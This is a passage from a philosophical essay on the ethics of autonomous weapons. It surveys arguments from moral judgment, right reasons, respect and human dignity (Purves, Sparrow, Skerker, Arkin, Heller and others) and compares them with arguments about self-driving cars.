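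Purves and his co-authors accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow to act and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to defend sending the soldier. But these percentages don't measure how bad each mistake is. If the machine's mistakes included attacking a school and the soldier's did not, the machine could kill more people despite choosing the wrong target less often. Also, if a program gives too little weight to children's lives, a thousand weapons running it will all share that flaw, whereas a thousand soldiers will differ in their judgment.

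These questions are about results, which is a problem for an argument that was supposed to hold however much technology improved. If a lack of moral judgment matters only because it leads to wrong killings, the objection would no longer apply once machines stopped killing wrongly. Purves and his co-authors say that their claims, if correct, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". But those claims would establish only that machines cannot exercise moral judgment. It would take a separate argument to show that this is a reason not to use them even when they choose correctly.

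### Choosing correctly for no reason

The right-reasons argument allows that machines might one day choose as well as people do. Its steps are roughly these.

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one has to take something to be a reason.
3. Machines cannot take anything to be a reason.
4. So a machine that decides whom to kill does not decide for the right reasons, even if it always chooses correctly.
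5. So there is always a moral reason against letting machines decide whom to kill.

Philosophers disagree about what step 2 involves. T. M. Scanlon thinks taking something as a reason is like believing that it counts in favour of an act. Mark Schroeder thinks the consideration must strike the person in a certain way, so that he finds himself thinking about it when he thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can do neither, and they reject Sparrow's assumption that advanced weapons would have beliefs, desires and values. If Butlin is right that some learning systems act for reasons in a minimal sense, step 3 is too strong. But the chess program's reason for giving up a knight is not moral, so a defender of the argument could limit it to moral reasons.

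The main support for step 1 comes from imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He isn't a sadist, but he doesn't see harm to others as a reason not to do something. He enlists, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers while obeying the rules about sparing civilians and avoiding excessive force. Another is a racist who fights in a just war and obeys the same rules, but kills because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Purves and his co-authors expect both soldiers to disturb people, and say that anyone who objects to sending the sociopath should also object to sending an autonomous weapon.

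They connect this reaction with a condition from just-war theory called *right intention*. Traditionally, it applies to the decision to go to war. A state that has been invaded may fight to defend itself, but not if it is using the invasion as a pretext to seize a neighbour's oil. Purves and his co-authors extend the condition to every soldier's acts on the battlefield. Intentions matter to how we judge an act. For example, a man who gives a woman flowers is generous if he wants to cheer her up, but spiteful if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. Some writers defend leaving right intention out of international law because intentions are hard to know, but that is only a reason not to try people for them.

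The racist gives the argument less support than the sociopath does, because someone could condemn the racist's motives for killing and have no complaint about a machine that has no motives. The sociopath is more like the machine, but it is hard to picture him without wondering what he would do if his orders changed or his officers looked away. The case stipulates that he keeps the rules, but people who feel uneasy about him may not quite believe it.

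Step 1 also seems too broad. A surgeon who cares nothing for her patients, and operates only because she enjoys the technique, also makes life-and-death decisions. If she had the best results in the hospital, many patients would choose her, and it isn't obvious that the hospital would be wrong to let them. Purves and his co-authors notice that when a machine does something admirable, such as sparing a child, there may be nobody to praise. They call this a *merit gap* and find it much less worrying than a responsibility gap. But if it hardly matters that a machine saves someone for no reason, the defender has to explain why it matters so much that a machine kills a legitimate target for no reason. The best answer is probably that killing needs a justification, and that whoever kills should be acting on it. The argument would then apply to killing and not to every life-and-death decision.

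Armies already contain some sociopaths, because recruiters can't identify them all. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing this is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight. They argue that a state that deliberately deployed racist soldiers would similarly be endorsing racist motives as well as tolerating them. An army that buys autonomous weapons likewise chooses to fight with machines that cannot care whom they kill.

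### The improved landmine

An ordinary landmine does not act for moral reasons either, but it doesn't choose anyone. Suppose engineers gave a mine sensors and software so that it exploded under soldiers and not under children. Purves and colleagues accept that this mine would face a serious moral objection that the crude one does not, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill, and it would not choose for the right reasons. They add that the objection has to be weighed against the civilian deaths that crude mines cause, and in that respect the improved mine is morally better.

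The result is still strange. The engineers might improve the mine in stages, starting with a spring that ignores anything lighter than a grown man, then adding a sensor that recognises the sound of boots, and finally a camera. Each stage spares more children, yet at some stage the mine is supposed to begin choosing and acquire a moral fault. Someone who thinks the engineers chose the victims at every stage, as people chose the kinds of radar in the Harpy's library, will say the mine never does either.

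Another problem is that if acting for a reason requires something like beliefs, the mine may not decide anything in the sense that matters for step 1, because it has nothing like beliefs. It would then be like an avalanche, which nobody faults for killing people without a good reason. A defender could answer that the fault lies with the people who let the mine determine who dies even though it cannot consider the question. But if the duty to have the right reasons falls on those people, their own reasons may be enough to satisfy it.

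### Whether the commander's reasons are enough

Áron Dombrovszki (2021) takes this view in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He notes that responsibility in an army passes up the chain of command, and he finds it plausible that commanders satisfy the condition if they give their orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want weapons without a moral sense because such weapons follow orders precisely. The likeness to a sociopath is therefore deliberate. But the army's preference doesn't explain why it would be right to use such a weapon.

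The sociopath's case is troubling even if his commanders had excellent intentions, so their reasons do not seem to make up for what he lacks. Purves and colleagues also reject the idea that soldiers' own intentions stop mattering when they act for the state. We care about a police officer's motives for an arrest even though she is on duty. But the police officer and the sociopath are people, and we expect people to recognize what they are doing to others. If a weapon is more like an artillery shell than a soldier, it isn't failing to do anything it ought to do, and we can judge only the commander's reasons.

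Whether those reasons cover a particular death depends on how the weapon picks its targets. A gunner who shells an enemy battery does not know whom he will kill, but he can say of each man there that he was helping to fire on the town. A commander could say the same of anyone killed by a weapon that recognises people by what they are doing to the town. But the drone killed the farmer because it had learned to look for tarpaulins, which no one would offer as a reason for killing anybody, even though the commander had a good reason for sending it out. The deployer's intention can therefore suffice when he could honestly give the features that guide the weapon as his reasons for killing, which is harder to guarantee with learned systems.

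*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons. It rejects this as a ground for preferring human troops, even ideal ones, and takes seriously the argument that autonomous weapons would save human lives.

Purves and colleagues would allow for that argument, because they do not ask for an absolute ban. They think there is a strong pro tanto reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions in war, but that it could be outweighed if the machines were significantly better than soldiers, for instance by making fewer mistakes. (They accept that the same reason may count against some driverless cars.) They still call the objection non-contingent, since better machines would outweigh it without removing it. In practice, the machines would have to be better than soldiers by some margin. If a weapon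 killed one fewer civilian than soldiers would, that might not be good enough, while fifteen fewer might be, and we cannot work out from the case of the sociopath how large the margin should be.

If Purves and his co-authors are wrong about what machines can do, and a machine could have excellent moral judgment and act for the right reasons, neither of their arguments would apply to it. They suggest that people might then be required to hand over *all* their moral decisions to the machine, which would be an odd consequence. Some philosophers think that no benefit could make up for losing control of one's own life in this way.

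### The moral room

Eggert's objection to weapons that merely behave as if they had duties draws on John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rulebook and hands back the answers it prescribes, so people outside think he understands Chinese. In the moral version, which Eggert takes from Mahi Hardalupas, the person receives moral problems and uses a moral rulebook to produce decisions.

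Eggert thinks that an agent complies with a duty only if it does what morality requires on purpose, knowing that it could have acted otherwise, so correct decisions alone are not enough. This takes moral receptiveness, which has three parts. The agent must perceive the moral features of a situation. It must be able to reason about them, including in situations it has not been trained for. And it must want to get the decision right and be troubled by the thought of getting it wrong.

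A learning system might acquire the first two abilities, at least in part. Eggert doubts, for example, that it could learn why it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. Better machines could remove that doubt, but they might still not meet her third condition, because a machine could make every such distinction without caring about any of them.

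Eggert holds that some decisions should be difficult. Bernard Williams made a related point with the story of Jim, who arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought it was probably right for Jim to accept, but he objected that utilitarianism, the theory that people should always do what produces the most happiness, makes the answer look obvious. If Jim shot the captive without hesitation and then carried on as usual, he would have failed to understand something about what he had done.

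It is less clear what Jim's distress would do for the captive he shoots. The captive might well prefer a calm Jim who would kill him instantly to a distressed one with poor aim. Receptiveness is easier to defend when it can change the decision. A soldier who hates the thought of killing the wrong person may look again before he fires. But a machine could be designed to look again too, and would not tire of it. So the defender of receptiveness has to claim that it has value even when it does not affect what happens. Eggert suggests this when she asks whether recognising that it matters to do right has value in itself.

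She doesn't claim that every decision requires receptiveness. Sorting recycling doesn't, but sentencing a criminal may, and she thinks receptiveness probably matters most in decisions about justice and in those that sacrifice someone innocent. The role premise can therefore apply to killing without applying to sorting rubbish. It also doesn't apply to some uses of weapons, because when the Phalanx shoots down a missile over an empty sea, there is no conflict of values to be troubled by. The case against delegation is stronger when a weapon must decide whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of the people crossing it.

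### Soldiers who are afraid or angry

Soldiers, whom the arguments for moral judgment would put in charge of killing, are often frightened, exhausted or furious. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin argues that robots might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. He relies mainly on a US Army survey of soldiers who had served in Iraq. Schieman says it recorded permissive attitudes to abuse and torture. Dakota Digital Academy's article adds that many of the soldiers admitted to war crimes, had seen war crimes that nobody reported, or did not know what counted as a war crime. Arkin concludes that a robot is worth using if it does better than the average soldier, even if it is not perfect.

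Arkin gives several reasons to think it could. A robot might have better sensors and process information faster. It would not be angry about the death of a friend or fear for its own life. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may have to shoot before he knows what the man is reaching for, but a robot could wait, because the army can replace it. Arkin's design includes a component that holds the laws of war and the orders for the mission. It blocks the weapon from firing unless every condition is met, and the robot does not fire if it is unsure.

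Howard's example is the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Armies can load the coordinates of hospitals and schools into a weapon before a mission, and software can look for a large red cross on a roof. Howard says a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital by itself. A human operator could have overridden it, but it would have warned him that he might be about to commit a war crime.

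If Arkin is right about how robots would perform, it is hard to tell the patients in that hospital that they should have faced the greater danger because a soldier can understand what he is doing. That understanding did not stop the soldiers in the survey. Even Schieman, who thinks people underestimate how hard the laws are to follow, says it is difficult to imagine a better moral reason for adopting such weapons than their potential to reduce avoidable harm. He adds that soldiers who break the law usually still understand what it requires, and he regards this as a moral achievement, although a victim might reply that it makes the crime worse.

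The survey's evidence that soldiers behave badly does not show that robots would behave well. Arkin's argument is also stronger for crimes soldiers commit in anger than for crimes they are ordered to commit. Robots without anger would not take revenge on a village against orders, but they would obey an order to destroy it unless they were programmed to refuse. Howard acknowledges that another army could design its robots to fire when in doubt. Soldiers sometimes disobey criminal orders because they feel pity or horror. An army whose robots had no feelings would lose this protection, though it would also avoid the danger from fear and rage.

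Some of Arkin's safeguards would work without a robot doing the killing. An air force could fit the component that blocks unlawful shots to an aircraft with a human crew, so that the crew decided whether to attack and the machine could only stop them. This would respect the role premise, because a moral agent would still make every decision to kill, and it would have protected the hospital if the coordinates were right. But the crew's fear and slow reactions would remain, and a machine that stopped them too readily could get them killed, whereas Arkin's robot can hold fire without putting a crew at risk.

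### Automating the rule of law

Arkin wants robots that obey the law because they may cause less harm. Duncan MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the ideals of law are themselves a reason to automate. The rule of law is meant to ensure that impartial principles govern people, rather than the will of whoever has power over them. But the people who apply those principles are biased, weak-willed and easily tired, while robots could apply them evenly. People would still write the programs, but they could do so calmly, with colleagues and interest groups checking the work, instead of deciding in the middle of a fight.

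MacIntosh gives the example of a government that is tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fears that, because of past religious conflicts, its allies would also use the weapons to take revenge on the other side and oppress it. The government could instead use autonomous weapons that it had programmed. MacIntosh thinks that this might be fairer, spare more lives and break the cycle of revenge. The demand that a moral agent make the decision looks much less attractive when that agent would be someone with a grudge.

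MacIntosh also answers the codifiability argument, arguing that nobody in a legal system has to master all of morality. Police officers arrest people but do not write the laws, and a corporal does not decide whether to go to war. A machine would therefore need only enough moral competence for its own job. He thinks higher-level work may even be easier to automate than lower-level work, so a machine might make a better general than foot soldier, because applying a rule to a description is easier for a computer than recognising what is in front of it. He imagines a program that asks a platoon leader about the importance of a target and the risk to civilians, then authorises or forbids the mission.

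When asked whether humans would have enough control if a machine gave the orders and soldiers carried them out, MacIntosh says what matters is whether *morality* is in control. His answer directly challenges the role premise. If moral rules determine who lives and who dies, he sees no further need for a person to apply them.

He considers the reply that law is a continuing argument about what its rules mean, not a set of clear rules. He says many cases have several defensible interpretations and no uniquely right one. A machine could pick one at random, assemble an argument for it from earlier cases, and produce a judgment that nobody could tell from a human judge's, because "good enough is all that law ever is". This argument is more persuasive for a dispute over a fence than for an air strike. Suppose one defensible reading of "proportionate" permits a strike that would kill eight villagers,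 and another forbids it. If a machine picked the first reading at random, the army would have no answer when the villagers' families asked why it had not picked the second. Human lawyers might also have disagreed about the strike, but each would have had to find a reason for the reading they chose.

MacIntosh thinks law involves more than obedience. He says that understanding it fully includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, which a blindly obedient robot would not know. He also holds that robots could take part in some elements of law and morality only if they could set their own goals and care about achieving them. These abilities are close to what Eggert thinks a moral agent needs, though MacIntosh doesn't think every job in the system requires them.

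The lowest-ranking jobs may require moral judgment more than his division of labour suggests. He notes that police officers can report that a law isn't working, which gives the people above them evidence that the law is bad. Similarly, soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd protect the people in front of them and give their commanders evidence that the order may be wrong. A machine could report that an order broke one of its rules, but if the order was lawful and still monstrous, someone would have to notice that the rules had failed. An army that had replaced everyone below the general with machines might have nobody in a position to notice.

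## Respect for the people a machine kills

The laws of war let soldiers shoot an enemy who runs at their trench with a rifle. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that if a machine shoots him instead, he loses a kind of respect that people owe each other even while they fight. This is a further reason for the role premise, and it would remain even if a general answered for his death and the machine judged the situation as well as any soldier.

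### Hostility as a relation between persons

The idea comes from *War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), an article about the Vietnam War. Nagel defended limits on killing that hold even when breaking them would do more good. He started from the claim that war is a relation between persons. Anyone who treats a person with hostility must justify it by something about that person, and the treatment must fit the justification. If a taxi driver overcharges a passenger, the passenger may argue about the fare but not mock the driver's accent, because the accent has nothing to do with the quarrel.

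In war, this principle limits both whom soldiers may attack and how. If a man is throwing grenades at a machine-gun post, the gunners may shoot him because they are responding to what he is doing. They may not shoot his wife and children nearby, even if doing so would distract him and let them capture him. Soldiers must also spare medics, because medics treat needs that the wounded have as human beings, not as fighters. Nagel condemned flamethrowers for a similar reason, since their burns injure a man far more than is needed to stop him fighting.

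The target need not be guilty of anything. We may fire at a conscript driving a tank towards us because he is dangerous, even if he feels deep regret and no hatred. But Nagel thought that an attack should express an attitude to the person attacked, who should be able to recognise himself as its object. He suggested, tentatively, that attackers should be able to justify the act to that particular victim. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me", but nobody could say to the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. Nagel wrote that an attack becomes a "purely bureaucratic operation" when attackers use people merely as the easiest route to a goal.

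Nagel was not writing about machines, and it is unclear whether his principle rules out using them to kill. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Michael Skerker and two of the philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, Purves and Jenkins, take the principle to be mainly about the target, who must be attacked for something he has chosen to do. A sophisticated weapon could meet that requirement by firing only at armed people. But the principle also requires an attitude, which a machine that feels and believes nothing does not have. Whether this matters depends on whether the attack can express the attitude of the person who sent the machine.

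### What it means to send a robot

Sparrow builds on Nagel in *Robots and Respect*. When soldiers check whether someone is a legitimate target, he argues, they acknowledge that the person might have a right not to be attacked. They treat the person as a human being even if they go on to kill them. If a robot picks the target, nobody seems to have done this, because nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

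One difficulty Sparrow sees is that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is a tool, the relation that matters is between the target and the officer who launches the robot. She does not know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a distant building. The victims may not even be determined when she launches the robot, but that is also true when soldiers lay a mine. If respect is possible with missiles and mines, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it would be impossible with robots. He adds that the comparison may only make people more uneasy about missiles and mines. But people who praise a robot for making complex decisions by itself can't easily claim that it merely carries out its commander's intentions.

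In his second argument, Sparrow grants that the officer stands in a relation to the people the robot kills, but says the relation is disrespectful. Whether an act is respectful depends partly on how people understand it. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead man feels nothing, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Which acts count as mutilation can change over time. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill, and infers that most people see this as deeply disrespectful of human life. Sending a robot would then be disrespectful largely because people understand it that way, as with a rude gesture.

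Defenders of robots object that a Hellfire missile kills a man in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow replies that if they treat the robot as the means by which the officer attacks people, they should judge that means as a whole, and not only the missile it fires.

The evidence from public opinion is harder to rely on. People may dislike killer robots because they expect them to shoot the wrong people, in which case the survey measures worry about mistakes. Skerker and colleagues add that the weapons people usually call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their targets, whereas robots need not be. Opinion could also change if soldiers came to prefer facing machines that waited for them to surrender. Sending frightened conscripts to fight them might then seem more contemptuous than sending machines.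 Sparrow concedes that his reliance on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty against these weapons.

Sparrow discusses the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which destroy far more. He answers that this preference doesn't justify using robots, because others forced the choice on them. He is right that someone can prefer the lesser of two threats without consenting to it. But if the people under attack found soldiers more degrading than robots, it would be odd for a distant public to overrule them about what insults them.

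### Whether dignity separates one death from another

Lawyers more often put the objection in terms of human dignity. Christof Heyns, who used to report to the United Nations on unlawful killings, described killing by autonomous weapons as "death by algorithm". Heyns (2017) argued that robots' autonomy is not comparable to that of people, who can act as free moral agents. In his view, a machine reduces the person it targets to data, and that person has nobody to appeal to.

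The philosopher Peter Asaro based his 2012 argument on the right to due process. In a passage that Skerker and colleagues quote, he described it as a right to question the rules, to question whether they fit the circumstances, and to appeal to human understanding. He concluded that people must make the decision to kill, because a machine that applies a rule can't consider such an appeal.

An enemy soldier can't appeal to a hidden sniper either. Asaro could answer that the sniper can raise the question on his behalf. If she sees him washing in a stream, she may decide that the rule permitting her to shoot was not meant for this case. The possibility of mercy then has value even for a man who doesn't know she is there. But its value depends on how often snipers hold their fire, and an army could also order a machine not to shoot people who are washing.

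Dignity arguments do not usually depend on how well machines perform. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, takes no side on whether machines could outperform people, because the argument is relevant either way. The arguments therefore depend more on the idea of dignity itself, which is open to dispute. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a 2022 article, points out that critics have not agreed on a feature that is common to all autonomous weapons, absent from all other weapons, and always incompatible with dignity.

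The usual explanations of why it is disrespectful for a machine to kill someone are open to objection, because most of them also apply to older weapons. An artillery crew working from a map also treats its targets as data. People killed by a bomb have no chance to plead. A mine kills without anyone deciding, at that moment, that this person should die. If "dignity" refers to how a death feels, an instant death from a robot may be better than a slow one from a bayonet.

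A critic can reply that the test is too strict. A doctor who objects to cigarettes because they damage the lungs need not show that nothing else does. Some critics accept that autonomous weapons share their fault with older ones. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, opens with a letter from the philosopher Günther Anders to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his small part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that technology allowed people to do such things unknowingly and indirectly, like screws in a machine.

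This reply keeps the objection but makes it a matter of degree. A government that wants to ban autonomous weapons and keep its artillery has to show that autonomous weapons are worse than artillery in the relevant way. Appealing to dignity isn't enough to show this. Nearly everyone agrees that soldiers who use an enemy's body for target practice violate that person's dignity, but the critic still has to say what makes a robot's attack similar.

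### A permission that soldiers give each other

Skerker and colleagues try to name the missing feature. They agree with Sparrow that autonomous weapons disrespect the enemy, but they trace the disrespect to a permission that soldiers give one another. They start from the claim that people have a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and can't do so without giving up some of their rights. For example, when police in a foreign country lawfully stop a tourist, they don't wrong her, because she has given up part of her right to be left alone so that they can protect others.

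Similarly, someone who enlists gives up only his right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. If he gave up the right altogether, anyone would be allowed to kill him. Enemy soldiers give up the same right in return, so soldiers on each side may attack those on the other without wronging the soldiers they kill.

No soldier signs such an agreement. Skerker and colleagues say only that we can model volunteers as having made it, and they leave conscripts aside. They also acknowledge that philosophers dispute the underlying doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to fight. They want to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and the doctrine could explain that even if it were false, as long as enough people believed it.

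The next step in the argument is that only a being with duties can hold a permission. A soldier can trust his enemy with permission to kill him only if the enemy understands what killing him means. Skerker and colleagues think this understanding requires a sense of one's own mortality and of how much one's own projects matter, and recognising that the same is true of others. They doubt that a machine could have either sense. An officer also can't pass her permission on to a machine. A client who shows her tax papers to an accountant has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive can't hand a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers therefore wrongs them, even if it kills only people whom her own troops would have been permitted to shoot.

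The tax example can also support the other side. The client could complain if another firm read her papers, but probably not if the accountant typed her figures into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet needs no permission, because the accountant is still doing the work. Skerker and colleagues accept this for rifles and guided missiles, which do not choose targets, but they think an autonomous weapon is more like the other firm.

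Skerker and colleagues consider the objection that nobody is wronged by the lack of a permission, whether the weapon is simple or sophisticated. If it is too simple to be an agent, the officer is the one who kills. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must have the abilities of a moral agent, so soldiers could give it permission too. They reply that a machine might follow the rules better than people do, because it detects more and reacts faster, without understanding anything about the value of life.

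That shows that a weapon can be accurate without being a moral agent, but not that an officer who uses an accurate weapon stops being the one who attacks the enemy. They need the delegation premise to establish the second claim, and a reader who thinks of the Harpy as an elaborate rifle will not grant it. They also take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save.

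### Missiles, snipers and drone pilots

A good argument from respect should rule out autonomous weapons without ruling out most of modern war. Suppose a missile officer on a submarine enters the coordinates of a naval base hundreds of miles away. He sees only numbers on a screen, and the sailors at the base cannot plead with him. If Heyns's objection were only about data and pleading, it would apply to this strike too. Nagel's principle permits the strike if the officer attacks the base for its part in the war. Skerker and colleagues permit it because he chooses the target, can understand how grave the choice is, and knows that an enemy could do the same to him and his fellow citizens.

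Artillery crews may not know whether anyone is in the place they are shelling. In *reconnaissance by fire*, soldiers shoot at places where the enemy might be hiding. The international lawyer Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, uses the practice to argue that a gap between what soldiers intend and whom they hit existed before autonomous weapons. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that those soldiers still understand what it is to kill a person, and that no machine does.

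But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon understands it too. Unlike the gunner, who chooses a place, she chooses a kind of target, perhaps hours before the strike. She may meet Nagel's standard better than he does, because a shell aimed at a barn kills whoever is inside, while her weapon might attack only the people firing from the windows.

Another hard case is a sniper who has killed so often that it no longer troubles her. Skerker and colleagues say she may still shoot, because permission depends on having the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not she uses it. A sociopathic sniper lacks this capacity, so on their view his victims are wronged. But both snipers might choose the same man and feel nothing when they shoot him. The first sniper gives him nothing that the second doesn't, so it is hard to see the difference between them as one of respect for him.

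Distance matters less than it may seem. A drone pilot who watches a man plant a bomb, and then fires at him from another continent, attacks him for what he is doing, and she may know more about him than an infantryman would. But the relation between killer and killed can disappear even when a person is formally in charge. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting systems with which an officer may approve as many as 80 recommended targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, which is hardly enough time to consider any of them as a person. An argument from respect may therefore be stronger against this kind of decision support than against an autonomous weapon whose commander spent a day studying a single radar station.

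### A war without human targets

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tests these arguments with a war that has no victims. Suppose two states agree to settle a dispute with autonomous weapons in a zone that contains no people. The machines follow the laws of war, and the loser accepts the result. Madock thinks such a war must be permissible because nobody suffers or dies. But the machines still could not respect their opponents or act for the right reasons, so he says the arguments from respect and reasons imply that the war is impermissible. He therefore rejects those arguments.

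Madock treats responsibility separately, because a machine might malfunction even in the empty zone and leave nobody to hold responsible. One of his answers is to accept that gap as a minor drawback compared with the many lives saved. However, Sparrow's original condition was that someone must be responsible for the *deaths* in a war, so a machine that only destroyed the wrong machine would not violate it.

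The contradiction arises only if the other arguments forbid every use of autonomous weapons, and their defenders need not say that. Sparrow is concerned with the relation between an attacker and the people under attack, and nobody is under attack in the empty zone. Skerker and colleagues object that soldiers have not given machines permission to kill them, but no soldier needs to give it there. The argument from right reasons is about decisions over life and death, and machines that shoot at each other make no such decisions. Similarly, we can let a medical student without a licence practise on a dummy and still think it important that she have one before she operates on patients.

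Madock concludes that the arguments overlook what matters most, preventing death and suffering. His example doesn't establish that, because it contains no people, and so no one who could suffer or be owed respect. It does show that an inability to respect people is no objection to a weapon that attacks only things. Anyone who calls autonomous weapons evil in themselves, as Sparrow does, should mean their use against people. The argument from respect could support a ban on that use, but it gives no reason to stop a warship's gun from shooting down an incoming missile. In Madock's example, the argument would apply as soon as a mechanic entered the zone to repair a machine and the other side's weapons took aim at him.

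(Madock is not recommending that armies deploy these weapons. He wants critics to look harder for the feature that makes using them wrong.)

### Real soldiers and ideal ones

Heller's main objection is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. He cites decades of psychological research showing that bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

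Schwarz and Renic reply that they know of no criticism that depends on soldiers being good. They object that a machine has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death, which remains true however badly soldiers behave. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that an army may use such a weapon only in situations where the state has shown that it would obey the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He thinks it would be ethically problematic to reject a machine that met the standard even though it would kill fewer civilians and cause soldiers less unnecessary suffering.

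The charge is fair against anyone who says that a soldier would show mercy where a robot would not, because that is a prediction about real soldiers. It does not apply to Skerker and colleagues, who require only a capacity that most bad soldiers also have. But their argument has the awkward result that a soldier who hates his enemies seems not to wrong one he kills within the rules, while an officer who sends a careful machine to kill the same man does wrong him. The man might care more about whether his attacker would notice him trying to surrender.

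Heller thinks a machine could recognise surrender. He argues that this is a matter of recognising objects, because soldiers surrender by visible signs, such as raising their hands or waving a white flag. Sparrow doubts that this covers every case. A badly wounded man lying apart from his comrades is no longer a legitimate target, even if he has not signalled anything, and a robot may be unable to tell him from a man waiting in ambush.

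Nagel's principle applies to both cases. A soldier who, enraged by a friend's death, shoots a man who has his hands up is attacking someone who has stopped doing what justified the hostility. A machine that held its fire would have treated that man better, even though it had no attitude toward him. But a machine that shot the wounded man would have failed him as badly as the soldier failed the man who was surrendering. If respect means attacking people only for what they are doing, critics have to ask how often soldiers and machines would each fire on someone who had stopped fighting.

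## Self-driving cars and the charge of a double standard

A driverless taxi can kill a cyclist, and it is no more a moral agent than a drone is. Yet few people say that only a moral agent may drive, and most judge the taxi by how well it drives. Sparrow, who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, applies the same test to cars. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, he and Mark Howard argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that once they are, the law should stop people from driving. Anyone who objects to letting a machine decide who dies in a war but accepts it on the road needs to explain the difference.

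### Objections that apply to both

Dombrovszki thinks the different attitudes to autonomous weapons and self-driving cars reflect a bias. He argues that nearly all the common objections to the weapons count against the cars too. Criminals could hack cars, which are always among civilians, just as an enemy could hack weapons. A weapon might fail to tell fighters from civilians, but a car also has to interpret a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules, and judge whether to exceed the speed limit slightly. There may be nobody to blame for a mistaken strike or for some fatal crashes. Philosophers who write about cars treat this as a problem to solve, perhaps by holding the manufacturer or the owner responsible, while many who write about weapons treat it as grounds for a ban.

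The fear that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start has no counterpart on the road. Dombrovszki replies that it applies to any military technology that gives one side a large advantage, as gunpowder once did. He concludes that people should either accept both technologies or reject both, unless someone finds a relevant difference. (He says he is criticising the debate, not defending the weapons.)

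Dombrovszki draws some of his comparisons between driving and war too quickly. People on the road usually want others to understand them, so they use indicators and wear bright jackets, whereas people on a battlefield hide and deceive. Dombrovszki mentions this in a note but thinks it doesn't affect the distinction between fighters and civilians, because everyone has an interest in keeping it clear. But a guerrilla fighter who dresses as a farmer has the opposite interest. Engineers might therefore make a car reliable long before they could make a weapon reliable in a village full of insurgents. That difference is contingent, though, and has nothing to do with moral agency.

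His conclusion also assumes that an objection which applies to both technologies must have the same result for both. That is true of an absolute objection, but a pro tanto objection could apply equally to cars and weapons and still be outweighed only for cars, if they saved enough lives.

### What might set weapons apart

Purves and colleagues saw that their argument about acting for the right reasons might also rule out driverless cars. They responded that cars have a peaceful purpose and would make lethal decisions only rarely, while weapons would make them all the time. Dombrovszki disputes these differences. Purves and colleagues also wrote that any machine making morally serious decisions should have to meet a high standard, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet it. They were therefore prepared to let the argument count against cars if the differences failed.

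Dombrovszki suspects that people are really hostile to autonomous weapons because they dislike things designed to kill. He answers that in a just war the purpose of such weapons is to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner. That may be the army's ultimate aim, but the army pursues it by killing, so a perfect anti-personnel weapon would kill every enemy soldier it was sent to kill, whereas a perfect car would never kill anyone.

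The purpose of weapons doesn't by itself explain why moral agency should matter, since a rifle is also made for killing. Moral agency matters if killing needs a justification and whoever kills should be acting on it, which is the most plausible version of the right-reasons argument. On that view, a weapon that picks out an enemy soldier needs a reason for killing him. A self-driving taxi that hits a cyclist because it misclassified her as a shadow has not decided to kill her, so there is no reason it should have had. But the same is true of the drone that killed the farmer in the valley. It was not meant to kill farmers, and his death was as much a failure as the cyclist's. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons because of deaths like his therefore can't excuse self-driving cars on the grounds that only weapons are made to kill.

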